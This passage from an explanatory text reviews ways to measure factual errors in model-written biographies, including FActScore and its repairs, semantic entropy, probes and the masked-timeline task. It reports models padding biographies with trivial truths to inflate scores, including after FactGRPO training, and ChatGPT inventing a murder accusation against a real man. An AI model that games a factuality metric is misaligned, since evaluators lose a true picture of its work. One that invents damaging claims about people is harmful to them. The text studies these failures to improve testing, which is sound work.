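Lage and Ostermann report that the ranking of ten models stayed the same, but in the middle row, unlike the other two, ChatGPT is narrowly ahead of GPT-4. The ten models' scores correlate above 0.99 across the setups, so even a crude setup can separate good models from bad ones, though it can't establish whether GPT-4 gets 73 or 50 per cent of its claims right.

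The 13-point fall in GPT-4's score between the first two rows comes from the judge alone, since the splitter is the same. The last row changes both the judge and the splitter. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the splitter alone by changing its instructions, which produced smaller claims. The average score on ordinary biographies barely moved, from 54.0 to 53.9 per cent, so the split can apparently matter much less on average than it does in a short text such as the one about Ekeland. On biographies full of trivial statements, the same change lowered the score from 83.0 to 75.9 per cent.

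### Padding with trivial truths

A model can raise its factual precision without adding useful information about the person. Suppose it adds ten true but trivial statements to the biography of Ekeland, such as "Marit Ekeland is a person" and "Marit Ekeland has a job". Eighteen of the twenty claims now have support, and the score rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

Core, the repair that Jiang and colleagues propose, filters the claims before the judge sees them. It needs a list of statements that are true of nearly anyone in the test, for example that the person exists or is famous. A language model trained to estimate probabilities then calculates how surprising each claim $c$ is, given each statement $h$ on that list $H$:

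$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\, -\log p(c \mid h)$$

A claim with a probability of 99 per cent has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 6.9. The program picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also drop any claim that follows from the list of general statements. Factual precision is then the share of the remaining claims that the record supports.

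Core would remove the ten empty statements from the padded biography, along with claim 5, which claim 6 implies, and claim 7, which claim 8 implies. Six of the remaining eight claims have support, so the score would be 75 per cent.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B (a small open model) and GPT-2 (from 2019) to write trivial or repetitive biographies.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
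|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, an obsolete model that wrote trivia outscored a much better model that wrote real biographies. With it, GPT-2 scored almost nothing.

Few models pad their biographies this heavily by default, and in *DnDScore*, removing duplicates from ordinary text changed most scores by no more than two per cent. Padding is a greater risk when developers use the score as a training target. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, rewards a model for claims that the evidence supports, even if they are irrelevant to the prompt. After this training, 36 per cent of the model's biographies contained irrelevant claims.

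### Two lives merged into one

A biography can be false even when each claim in it is true of someone, if the claims describe different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure from American football. A Llama model's biography of Hanley gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography has a FActScore of 100 per cent.

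Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same individual. It then finds the one real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page. If $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group of claims in biography $y$ and $C_i^*$ is the matching page, the score is

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_i \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

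One biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. Its FActScore was 100 per cent and its D-FActScore was 71 per cent. D-FActScore does not penalise a text that clearly describes two people with the same name, because it checks the claims about each person against that person's own page.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average), and gave models retrieved passages that could be about any of the people with that name. When human annotators scored biographies by two open models, the D-FActScores were 8 to 16 per cent lower than the FActScores. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The names were chosen to be ambiguous, so the gap would be smaller in a test of people with unusual names. The method also needs a page for each namesake, and private people rarely have one.

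A biography that merges different people's lives is a mix-up rather than a confabulation. D-FActScore gives it a lower score but doesn't show that the mix-up is the reason, so the tester still has to look up where each wrong detail came from.

### Claims that nobody can check

Models also write sentences that no record could confirm, such as "Ekeland is a pillar of her community". FActScore treats every atomic claim as checkable and would probably mark this one as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia itself.

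VeriScore, a 2024 method by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each one refers to. It then checks them against web search results. It would extract "Ekeland has two children" because somebody could check it, even if the tester's record doesn't mention her family.

SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published the same year, removes claims irrelevant to the question in a separate step. According to Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore's developers objected that this step also removes many verifiable claims. VeriScore therefore omits it and, as a result, credits irrelevant truths. When Amatya and colleagues filtered those out, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method whose models wrote long answers. Testers have to choose between losing some good claims and crediting some irrelevant ones, and they should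 report how many claims their filter removed.

### What a short biography leaves out

Factual precision does not measure omissions. Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models from 2023, had nearly the same FActScore at the same size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 50 claims and Alpaca's about 17. A reader would learn far more from Vicuna but would also read about three times as many falsehoods. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) uses the simplest remedy and reports the number of claims alongside the precision score.

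SAFE combines the two in one score. If $S$ of a biography's $T$ claims have support, its precision is $P = S/T$. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$, up to a maximum of 1:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The table applies this to three invented biographies, with targets of 10 and 20 claims.

| Biography | Supported claims | Precision | $F_1@10$ | $F_1@20$ |
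|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true facts | 2 of 2 | 100% | 33% | 18% |
| The biography of Ekeland | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| A long biography | 24 of 40 | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The biography with 16 unsupported claims scores best with a target of 20, but the biography of Ekeland scores best with a target of 10. The tester chooses the target, and published choices vary widely. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers, while the developers of one method they reproduced had used 100.

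For a little-documented person, the best answer may be two true facts and an admission that the model knows no more. The recall term gives that answer the lowest score in the table. The term suits tests on famous people, since any good biography of them could reach the target, but in a test on obscure people it penalizes a model for admitting the limits of its knowledge instead of confabulating.

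Recall in this sense also measures the number of facts without showing which ones are missing. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) starts from the record instead. It takes biographies of 524 computer scientists by Gemini 2.5 Pro and a list of facts collected about each scientist, and estimates how often a biography is consistent with a listed fact. The number of facts depends on the person, so nobody has to set a common target. But a test written from the record can miss invented details, so a tester needs to check the claims in the text against the record to find inventions, as well as look for the recorded facts in the text to find omissions.

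### One damaging claim

Suppose the model replaces the claim about Ekeland's two children with "In 2016 the authorities suspended her licence for insurance fraud", which is not in the profile. The biography still scores 80 per cent, with eight of its ten claims supported, because FActScore gives every claim the same weight.

The score would be far higher if the biography contained 39 true and informative claims about Ekeland alongside the invented fraud. Its factual precision would be 97.5 per cent, and its error rate of 2.5 per cent would be lower than gpt-5-thinking's average without browsing. None of the repairs would change this much. Core removes trivial claims and D-FActScore checks for a second person, but this biography would contain neither. VeriScore would keep the fraud because it is verifiable, but count it as only one failure in 40. The $F_1$ score with a target of 20 claims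 would be 99 per cent.

The 39 true claims may make the fraud more believable, as the true family details may have done in the answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

OpenAI's card partly measures this in another test, on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The grader separates major from minor errors, and the card reports how many responses contain at least one major error. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking had 78 per cent fewer such responses than o3. A test of biographies could count errors in a similar way. Before reading any output, the tester would list the kinds of claim that can harm a person, such as crimes, professional misconduct and serious illness. The tester would then report the share of people about whom the model invented at least one such claim.

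## Asking the same question again to find arbitrary answers

Checking a model's claims one by one requires a record, and most private people have left too little in writing for that. A tester without a record can still get some evidence by asking the same question several times. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, so its answer tends to change. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But if the training text repeats a misprinted date, the model gives that date a high probability and will usually repeat it, so asking again usually won't reveal the error.

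A tester can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. A person has only one date of birth, so if a model gives ten different dates, at least nine are false. This doesn't work for questions that can have several true answers. A model that names three different employers for Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist, could be right about all three.

The tester should ask the question in a new conversation each time, because the model will probably repeat its earlier answer if that answer is in the input. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, must be above zero. At zero the program nearly always picks the most probable token, so even a guess will usually come back unchanged.

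### Semantic entropy step by step

A simple count of different answers would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by measuring variation in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in its input, because "Paris" alone states nothing.
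3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, and then the entropy of those shares.

If group $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This is the *discrete* version, which works with any chatbot. The standard version also uses the probability of each answer's tokens, which some companies don't disclose. The two versions performed similarly. The formula uses natural logarithms, so its values are in nats, not bits.

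Suppose a tester asks ten times for Ekeland's date of birth.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | $-10 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = \ln 10$ | 2.30 |
| The same wrong date nine times, another date once | $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$ | 0.33 |
| The same date ten times | $-1 \ln 1$ | 0 |

The highest possible score is the natural logarithm of the number of answers. It is 2.30 for ten answers and 1.10 for three, so scores based on different numbers of answers are not comparable.

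The wrong date in the middle row gets a low score because the model is very likely to give it. Low semantic entropy is evidence that a model tends to give the same answer, but that answer may be false. The score also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. Nine refusals and one accusation of murder would score 0.33 too, so a tester looking for harmful made-up claims has to read every answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2024 on five sets of questions and six open models. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. The wrong answers included errors learned from the training text, which the method is not designed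 to find, so the team regards these results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

### Applying it to a biography

When a model writes a whole biography again, the text can change for reasons other than confabulation. One version may start with Ekeland's family and the next with her career, even if the model has the same information about both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the biography into claims and, for each claim, have a language model write six questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times. The researchers then calculate the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and average it over the six questions.

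Here is how this might work for the claim that Ekeland spent two years as a ship's doctor, with three questions instead of six:

| Question | New answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What was Ekeland's first job? | army dentist; lecturer; school dentist | 1.39 |
| Where did she work after university? | on a ship; in Tromsø; in Oslo | 1.04 |
| How long did her first job last? | two years; two years; three years | 0.56 |

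The average is 1.00, out of a possible 1.39 for four statements, so the claim looks doubtful.

A question that reveals the claim being checked can hide a confabulation. If the question is "How long did Ekeland work as a ship's doctor?", the model may well answer "two years" every time, even if she never went to sea. The instructions for writing questions forbid such wording, but Farquhar and colleagues still found that badly targeted questions caused most of the method's errors.

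They also needed a rule for refusals. If more than half of the new answers contain words such as "unknown" or "not available", the claim gets the maximum uncertainty for that question. This is reasonable because a model that states a person's job in a biography and then says it is unknown when asked directly has probably invented it.

Their test set, FactualBio, contains biographies that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers checked all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 to be false. They compared semantic entropy with two simpler methods. In the first, they showed GPT-4 the claim and asked whether it was likely to be true. In the second, P(True), they also showed it the new answers, asked the same sort of question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

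Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. When the team discarded the most doubtful claims, it also left the most accurate set until a fifth of the claims were gone, at which point P(True) did slightly better. A fifth is only 30 claims, so even a perfect detector would have left 15 false ones among the remaining 120. FactualBio shows that the method can work on biographies, but it covers few people and a single model that is now old, so it gives little idea of how well the method would work today.

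### Results from 2025 and 2026

Repeated questioning has worked less well on long texts than on short answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested semantic entropy on two Llama models. On trivia questions its AUROC was 0.91 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger, but on long answers it fell to 0.72 and 0.71.

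*Embedding Trust* (2025) used semantic entropy to predict the factual precision of whole biographies. Entropy explained about 14 per cent of the variation in precision for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 2 per cent for Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. A single entropy score for a whole biography therefore seems to be of little use, though this doesn't contradict the FactualBio result, which is for individual claims.

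The six questions per claim may also be unnecessary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring claims by repeated sampling. The simplest method samples several new responses to the original prompt and measures how strongly each entails the claim. If two of ten new biographies say that Ekeland was a ship's doctor, the claim scores about 0.2 out of 1. This method did at least as well as the more complex ones. Removing low-scoring claims made long answers much more factual.

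This method also takes less computation, since it checks every claim against the same ten biographies, while the version with questions needs 180 new answers for a biography of ten claims. But a new biography may omit a true detail because it is minor, which lowers the claim's score even though the model never contradicted it.

The two-answer safeguard of Kalai and colleagues, the smallest version of the method, reduced wrong answers from GPT-5 and three other leading models. Repetition therefore still catches some errors in models much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, although the test used short factual questions rather than biographies.

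### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it processes text. It can estimate uncertainty from a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. This training doesn't require correct answers, because the target is calculated from the model's own repeated answers. A trained probe can make its prediction before the model generates its first token. These probes worked better on new kinds of question than probes trained to predict correctness, but they did not perform as well as full sampling.

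Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labelled errors instead. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the names, dates and citations in long answers, and the probes learned to flag the unsupported ones. The table gives the AUROC on long answers. For the last row, they also added small trainable parts to the model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 |
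| Simple probe | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe with added parts | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The best probes found about 70 per cent of the unsupported details when their threshold was set so that they wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported ones. In a biography with 30 true details and 10 invented ones, such a probe would flag about seven of the invented details and three of the true ones.

The probe would probably do worse on obscure people. Its biography prompts were about famous people, and the labels counted a detail as hallucinated if the web search found too little evidence either way. It may therefore have learned to flag true details that nobody has put online. It can also miss a false connection between real things. If Ekeland studied in Oslo and the model writes "Bergen", the probe has no invented name to flag, because Bergen is a real city.

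A tester can't read a closed chatbot's internal activations, but can give its text to an open model and run a probe on that model's activations. Across the five open models that Obeso and colleagues tried, a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text.

### False answers that stay the same

Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes. Some of these are learned errors, but a model can also invent the same answer every time. If it has no information about where a Norwegian dentist studied, it may always name Oslo because that is the most likely guess for any Norwegian dentist.

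*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on wrong answers from four open models to trivia and science questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse. The definition partly explains this gap, since an error that never varies has an entropy near zero. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at a temperature of 1.

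They also found that in larger models, errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repetition would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

A second model can help catch errors that the first model repeats consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If two models each give a fixed but different birthday for Ekeland, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less conclusive, because both models may have learned the same misprint.

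Post-training can also make answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question from the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B. The share of questions whose ten answers all meant the same thing was 1.0 per cent for the base version and 28.5 per cent for the chat version. The entropy for such questions is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to detect errors. In another family of models, most of the increase came from training on people's preferences between answers. The effect depends heavily on the training method, though, and for one model trained partly on preferences the share was only 0.5 per cent. The share could also be much lower for obscure birthdays, because Liu's main question set, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions, for which a model may well have learned fixed answers.

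In a biography, one invention can also make the next more consistent across repeated answers. Once the text says that Ekeland was a ship's doctor, a ship and a captain follow naturally. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The claims that followed were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. The method of Farquhar and colleagues may share this weakness, because it includes the preceding text when it asks its questions. A false premise has even more chances to recur in a long memoir, and *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes the generated entries it checked as coherent narrative, not random noise.

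### Answers that vary for other reasons

True answers can get a high score if the grouping is too strict. Asked about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not entail the full date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. If five answers give Ekeland's correct date of birth and five give only the correct year, the semantic entropy is 0.69, about twice the score when nine of ten answers give the wrong date.

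For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This groups the date with the year, but it could also hide real differences. "Bergen" and "Oslo" are both compatible with "Norway", so all three might end up in one group if the program compares each new answer only with "Norway". In one case, Farquhar and colleagues found that the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the difference mattered to the question. They recommend reading some of the groups before relying on the scores.

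A model may also vary between two answers it learned. If the training text contains both 2011, the year Ekeland opened her practice, and the misprint, 2001, the model might give each about half the time. The entropy is again 0.69, although the model invented neither year.

### Repetition with and without a record

A tester who only wants to show that a model is guessing can repeat a question instead of checking the answer against a record. If the question has only one true answer, the tester can also work out the minimum number of false answers. For example, if the largest group of matching answers contains four out of ten, at least six are false. A tester could ask for a private person's birth date, birthplace and year of marriage and report this minimum for each without collecting any family papers. For a short question, Farquhar and colleagues say that about five samples are enough, and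 they estimate that the whole process, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

To find out whether a stable answer is true, the tester needs a record. The two kinds of evidence also sort errors better together than either does alone:

| | Record confirms the answer | Record contradicts it | Record is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers agree | probably a known fact | learned error or fixed invention, so look for a source | undecided |
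| Repeated answers differ | partial information or a lucky guess | probably a confabulation | probably a confabulation |

If ChatGPT gave the same murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen each time it was asked, semantic entropy would have been low and the test would not have flagged the accusation. Only a check against court records, newspapers or Holmen's own testimony could have shown that it was false.

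## Filling a gap in a person's timeline

Repeated questions can show that a model is guessing about someone's life, but not how close its guesses come to what happened. Sui and colleagues measured that closeness in a November 2025 study of little-documented people from the Black Writing and Thought Collection. They gave a model a dated list of events from one person's life, with one event hidden, and told it to write the missing event. This *masked-timeline task*, or narrative cloze, resembles a historian's work with an incomplete archive.

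### From documents to a hidden event

The task has five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads the archive's documents about a person and writes a timeline. Each event is one sentence of at most 30 words, with a date if the documents allow one and a short quotation as evidence.
2. o3 labels each event with one of five types: role (jobs and titles), relational (dealings with other people), agentive (actions), observational (things the person witnessed) or cognitive (beliefs and opinions).
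3. A program replaces one event with a placeholder but leaves its date visible.
4. The model under test reads the timeline and writes the missing event in one sentence. In half of the runs it also sees the event's type label.
5. A program compares the new sentence with the hidden one and decides whether they are similar enough to count as a match.

The timelines of the study's 156 people have a median of six events, so a model typically has about five others to work from.

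A timeline for Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist, might look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Ekeland begins studying dentistry in Bergen. |
| 2011 | (hidden) |
| 2014 | Ekeland argues in a Bodø newspaper for fluoride in drinking water. |

The hidden sentence is "Ekeland opens her own dental practice in Bodø." A model with no information about Ekeland could still come close, because someone studying dentistry in 2006 has probably started work by 2011, and the model could guess the place from the newspaper. It could just as reasonably write that she graduated, which would not match the hidden sentence.

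For the comparison in step 5, the team used story-emb, an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. It puts more weight on the course of a story than on its subject, so two sentences about dentists should not get similar lists merely because both mention teeth. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists for the two sentences, their similarity on a scale up to 100 is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 100 \times \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

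Two lists that point in the same direction score 100, and two at right angles score 0. A model's accuracy is the share of hidden events for which its sentence scores at least 73.13.

### How good the timelines are

Three annotators checked 30 of the 156 timelines and judged 98.3 per cent of the event sentences and 93.3 per cent of the type labels correct. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.791, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. o3 therefore seems to have invented very little, which matters because this test uses its sentences as the record.

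Coverage was worse, as the annotators found the most significant events in only two thirds of the timelines, although o3 was told to include everything meaningful about the person. If o3 left Ekeland's marriage out of the timeline, and a model wrote "Ekeland marries" in place of a hidden event from the same year, the answer would count as a miss even though the event was real.

Sui and colleagues also ran two automatic checks with OLMo-2-32B. When they revealed the hidden sentence a few words at a time, the model's reconstructions grew steadily more similar to it. This was expected, since a model that can see most of a sentence has little left to guess. When they hid two or three neighbouring events at once, similarity fell. This result is more informative because it suggests that neighbouring events help a model work out the missing one. Neither check compares the timelines with the documents,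 so the evidence for the timelines' accuracy comes from the 30 that people read.

### What counts as a match

The cut-off of 73.13 comes from one annotator's judgements. This annotator read OLMo-2-32B's reconstructions for the same 30 people and scored each 1 if it caught the gist of the hidden event, even with small details wrong, or 0 if it contradicted the event, described a different one or was irrelevant. The team then tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one that agreed best with these scores.

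They measured agreement by macro-F1. For one label, say "similar", let $TP$ be the events to which both the cut-off and the annotator give that label, $FP$ those to which only the cut-off gives it, and $FN$ those to which only the annotator does. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro-F1, the average of this value for "similar" and for "different", was 0.805 at a cut-off of 73.13. If the two labels were equally common and the mistakes evenly split, the cut-off would disagree with the annotator on about one event in five.

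Mistakes at that rate would make models look more alike than they are. A model that got the gist of 60 per cent of events right would score about 56 per cent, because the cut-off would reject a fifth of its good answers and accept a fifth of its bad ones. A model that got 30 per cent right would score about 38 per cent, so the real difference of 30 points would appear as 18. The figure of 0.805 is also probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the cut-off using the same labels. And since OLMo-2-32B wrote every sentence the annotator read, nobody knows whether the cut-off of 73.13 suits other models' writing styles equally well.

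The annotator thought that scoring answers as either 0 or 1 was too harsh on near misses, which were right except for one critical detail. They also noticed that the model was better at broad statements about a person than at specific facts, and that it often gave events the wrong date or repeated events from elsewhere in the timeline. A simple program that copied the event next to the gap might therefore get some matches. The published results include no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how far above zero a model with no insight would score.

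The paper's example of Tyrone Guyton shows how little can be learned about a reconstruction from the fact that it passed. According to District Judge Patel's opinion in his mother's lawsuit, two police officers in Emeryville, California, shot Guyton, who died of his wounds on 1 November 1973, aged 14. The reconstructions for him scored 83.87, 77.0 and 74.05. All three pass, the last by less than a point, and they count equally toward a model's accuracy.

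A high score also doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction describes the right event. According to The E'ville Eye's *The 1973 Emeryville Police Killing of 14-Year-Old Tyrone Guyton*, a grand jury refused to indict the officers about a week after the shooting, and later reopened the case with the same result. Suppose a timeline hides the second decision and a model describes the first. The two descriptions have nearly the same plot, so an embedding that emphasises plot may well score them as similar. A historian would call them different events, because the second shows that somebody got the case reopened.

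### Results for 18 models

The results table covers 18 models, although the paper's text gives 19. The team tested each model with seven prompts, both with and without the type label, which makes 252 accuracy figures. Only 21 reach 50 per cent, and 12 of those are from GPT-5-chat. Its best result, 59.7 per cent, is the highest in the table.

The seven prompts are a plain instruction and six versions of it that add wording from earlier research on hallucination or creativity. The averages below are calculated from the published figures for runs with the type label.

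| Prompt | What it adds to the plain instruction | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-Shot | an order to use a named document that the model cannot see | 45.1% | 27.0–57.1% |
| Plain | nothing | 44.5% | 29.2–55.5% |
| Human-Oriented Hallucination | a request for something clever, original or interesting | 44.1% | 30.2–55.9% |
| Confabulation | the team's own 2024 definition of confabulation | 43.8% | 25.7–56.1% |
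| LLM Discussion | the role of a historian and storyteller in a group discussion | 42.5% | 23.7–59.7% |
| Eccentric Automatic Prompts | the role of a historian on a mission for social justice | 37.4% | 0.6–58.8% |
| HaluEval | an order to write a plausible but false answer | 28.0% | 9.0–41.7% |

Encouraging the models to invent did not help on average. Only the Null-Shot prompt beat the plain instruction, by less than a point, and that may be because the team included the title, collection and year of a real source document in it. The model couldn't read the document's text, but the title of a document about Ekeland, such as "Fluoride in Northern Norway", would be a clue to the missing event.

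Some models' scores changed more between prompts than the averages did. Asking the model to play a historian on a mission raised OLMo-2-7B from 38.5 to 58.8 per cent, nearly the best score in the table, but lowered the larger OLMo-2-32B from 48.4 to 34.3. Two Gemma models produced unreadable output with this prompt and scored under 3 per cent. Without them, the prompt's average would be about 42. OLMo-2-7B scored almost 19 points above GPT-4o with this prompt, but 7 points below it with the plain prompt.

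The HaluEval row reveals the most about the scoring. The models were instructed to write something factually wrong, so a low score may simply mean that they did so. Yet GPT-5-chat's sentences matched the hidden event 41.7 per cent of the time. Either the model failed to write something wrong, or it changed a detail and left the story close enough to count as a match. The figures can't separate these explanations, but the second would mean that a match can include a deliberate falsehood. Phi-4 had the lowest score in the row, 9.0 per cent. It often refused to make anything up with this prompt, and the test counted its refusals as misses.

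Temperature made much less difference. In the main runs, the models always picked the most probable token. The team repeated the test on ten models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. With the plain prompt, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 changed no model's accuracy by more than 2 points. At 1.2, nine of the ten scored about 1 to 5 points lower than at 0.2, while the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, gained about 3.

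The prompts that were hard for one model were, to some extent, also hard for the others. Kendall's W, which is 1 if the prompts have the same order of difficulty for every model and 0 if there is no agreement between the orders, was 0.403. A tester who finds a good prompt for one model therefore can't assume that it will suit another.

Sui and colleagues also looked for signs that models with undisclosed training data did better because that data included text about these people. They compared these models with OLMo-2 models of similar general ability, whose training data they had searched for the names, and found no significant difference on average. The comparison is too coarse to rule out a moderate advantage. OLMo-2-7B scored 4.1 points below Llama-3.1-8B, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.4 points below to 1.3 above, and scored lower on 12 of 14 prompt settings. Llama's training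 data may include more about the 156 people, or Llama may just be better at the task.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 may well score higher, but it would still be uncertain what a match means.

### What a miss means when guessing is compulsory

Even at its best, GPT-5-chat missed about 40 per cent of the hidden events. This figure is not a confabulation rate, because the plain instruction requires the exact missing event in one concise sentence with no additional commentary. A model that follows it can't decline to answer or explain that several things might have happened, so a wrong answer isn't evidence that the model tends to make things up.

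A correct answer doesn't show that the model had learned the fact, either. A model that correctly writes "Ekeland opens a dental practice in Bodø" may have inferred it from her studies and the newspaper. If so, it filled the gap in the same way as a model that wrote "Ekeland joins a hospital in Bodø", and only the record shows which answer is correct. Accuracy on this task therefore mainly measures how predictable the missing event is from the events around it, together with what the model learned about the person in training.

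To use this task to test for confabulation, a tester would have to penalize wrong guesses and let the model answer that the timeline doesn't show what happened. If a match earned one point, a miss lost one and declining scored zero, GPT-5-chat's best run would average 0.19 points per event (0.597 minus 0.403). GPT-4o, which matched 45.4 per cent with the plain prompt and the type label, would average −0.09, so it would do better to decline every time. It would be useful to know how often each model declined, and on which events.

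The tester would also need to decide how to treat reasonable guesses. "She probably started work as a dentist around this time" is a fair inference from Ekeland's timeline, and the word "probably" marks it as one, whereas "She spent two years as a ship's doctor" is a confabulation if it has no basis. The published task requires both to be written as flat statements and scores them only on how closely they resemble the hidden sentence.

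### The case for inventing on purpose

Sui and colleagues want the models to guess, a practice they call *critical confabulation*. The name comes from "critical fabulation", the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman's term for writing that uses both archival evidence and imagination to tell the stories of people whom archives left out, especially enslaved people. Clerks, newspapers and libraries chose to record some people carefully and others hardly at all, so a historian who writes only what the documents confirm will neglect the same people.

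Part of the team's argument for using language models is that no historian can read a large archive as closely as a few letters. A model could go through the whole archive and propose events that might fill the gaps, and historians could then decide which are worth pursuing. Sui and colleagues had already suggested in their 2024 paper that the tendency to confabulate may be closely tied to the ability to write a coherent story. If so, the ability that produces false biographies might be useful to someone who wants a plausible story and knows that it is only plausible.

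In the experiment, the sentence the model invents has to fit a known date and the events before and after it. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the task easier than real archival work, because a historian usually doesn't know that an event is missing, much less its date and type. The team acknowledges that finding unknown gaps is harder and leaves it for later work.

How useful the suggestions are depends mostly on whether anyone can check them. Suppose a model proposes that Ekeland opened her own practice in 2011. If the business register for that year survives, a historian knows where to look, and a wrong suggestion would waste only an afternoon. If no records survive, the historian can't test the suggestion, however plausible it sounds. Even at GPT-5-chat's best rate, about four in ten suggestions would be wrong, and they would read much like the correct ones.

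The strongest objection is that readers may later mistake such a sentence for evidence. The models write in the same style as o3's summaries of real documents, and two of the prompts tell them to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". Once somebody copies the result into a database or a family history without a label, the next reader has no reason to doubt it. A later model may also be trained on it.

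*Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes software, already in use, that turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. The officer then completes and submits the draft. A police report is often the only official account of an incident, and it affects decisions about detention, plea bargains and trials. An invented detail could do damage because there is no second account to contradict it. The same may be true of an invented detail about a little-documented person's life. However, the police software starts from a recording of the event, while the masked-timeline task gives the model no record of the event.

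Sui and colleagues warn that careless reconstruction could add to the harm that archives have already done. They still have to build safeguards, including provenance tracking, which would record where each statement came from. In a case like Guyton's, reconstruction could also harm living people. If it assigned a shot or a decision to the wrong officer, it would be a false accusation, even if it fitted the timeline. The case for critical confabulation is reasonable when a historian uses it to brainstorm privately and checks the results, but much weaker for anything that goes into a public record before the safeguards exist.

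### When the supplied text contains no answer

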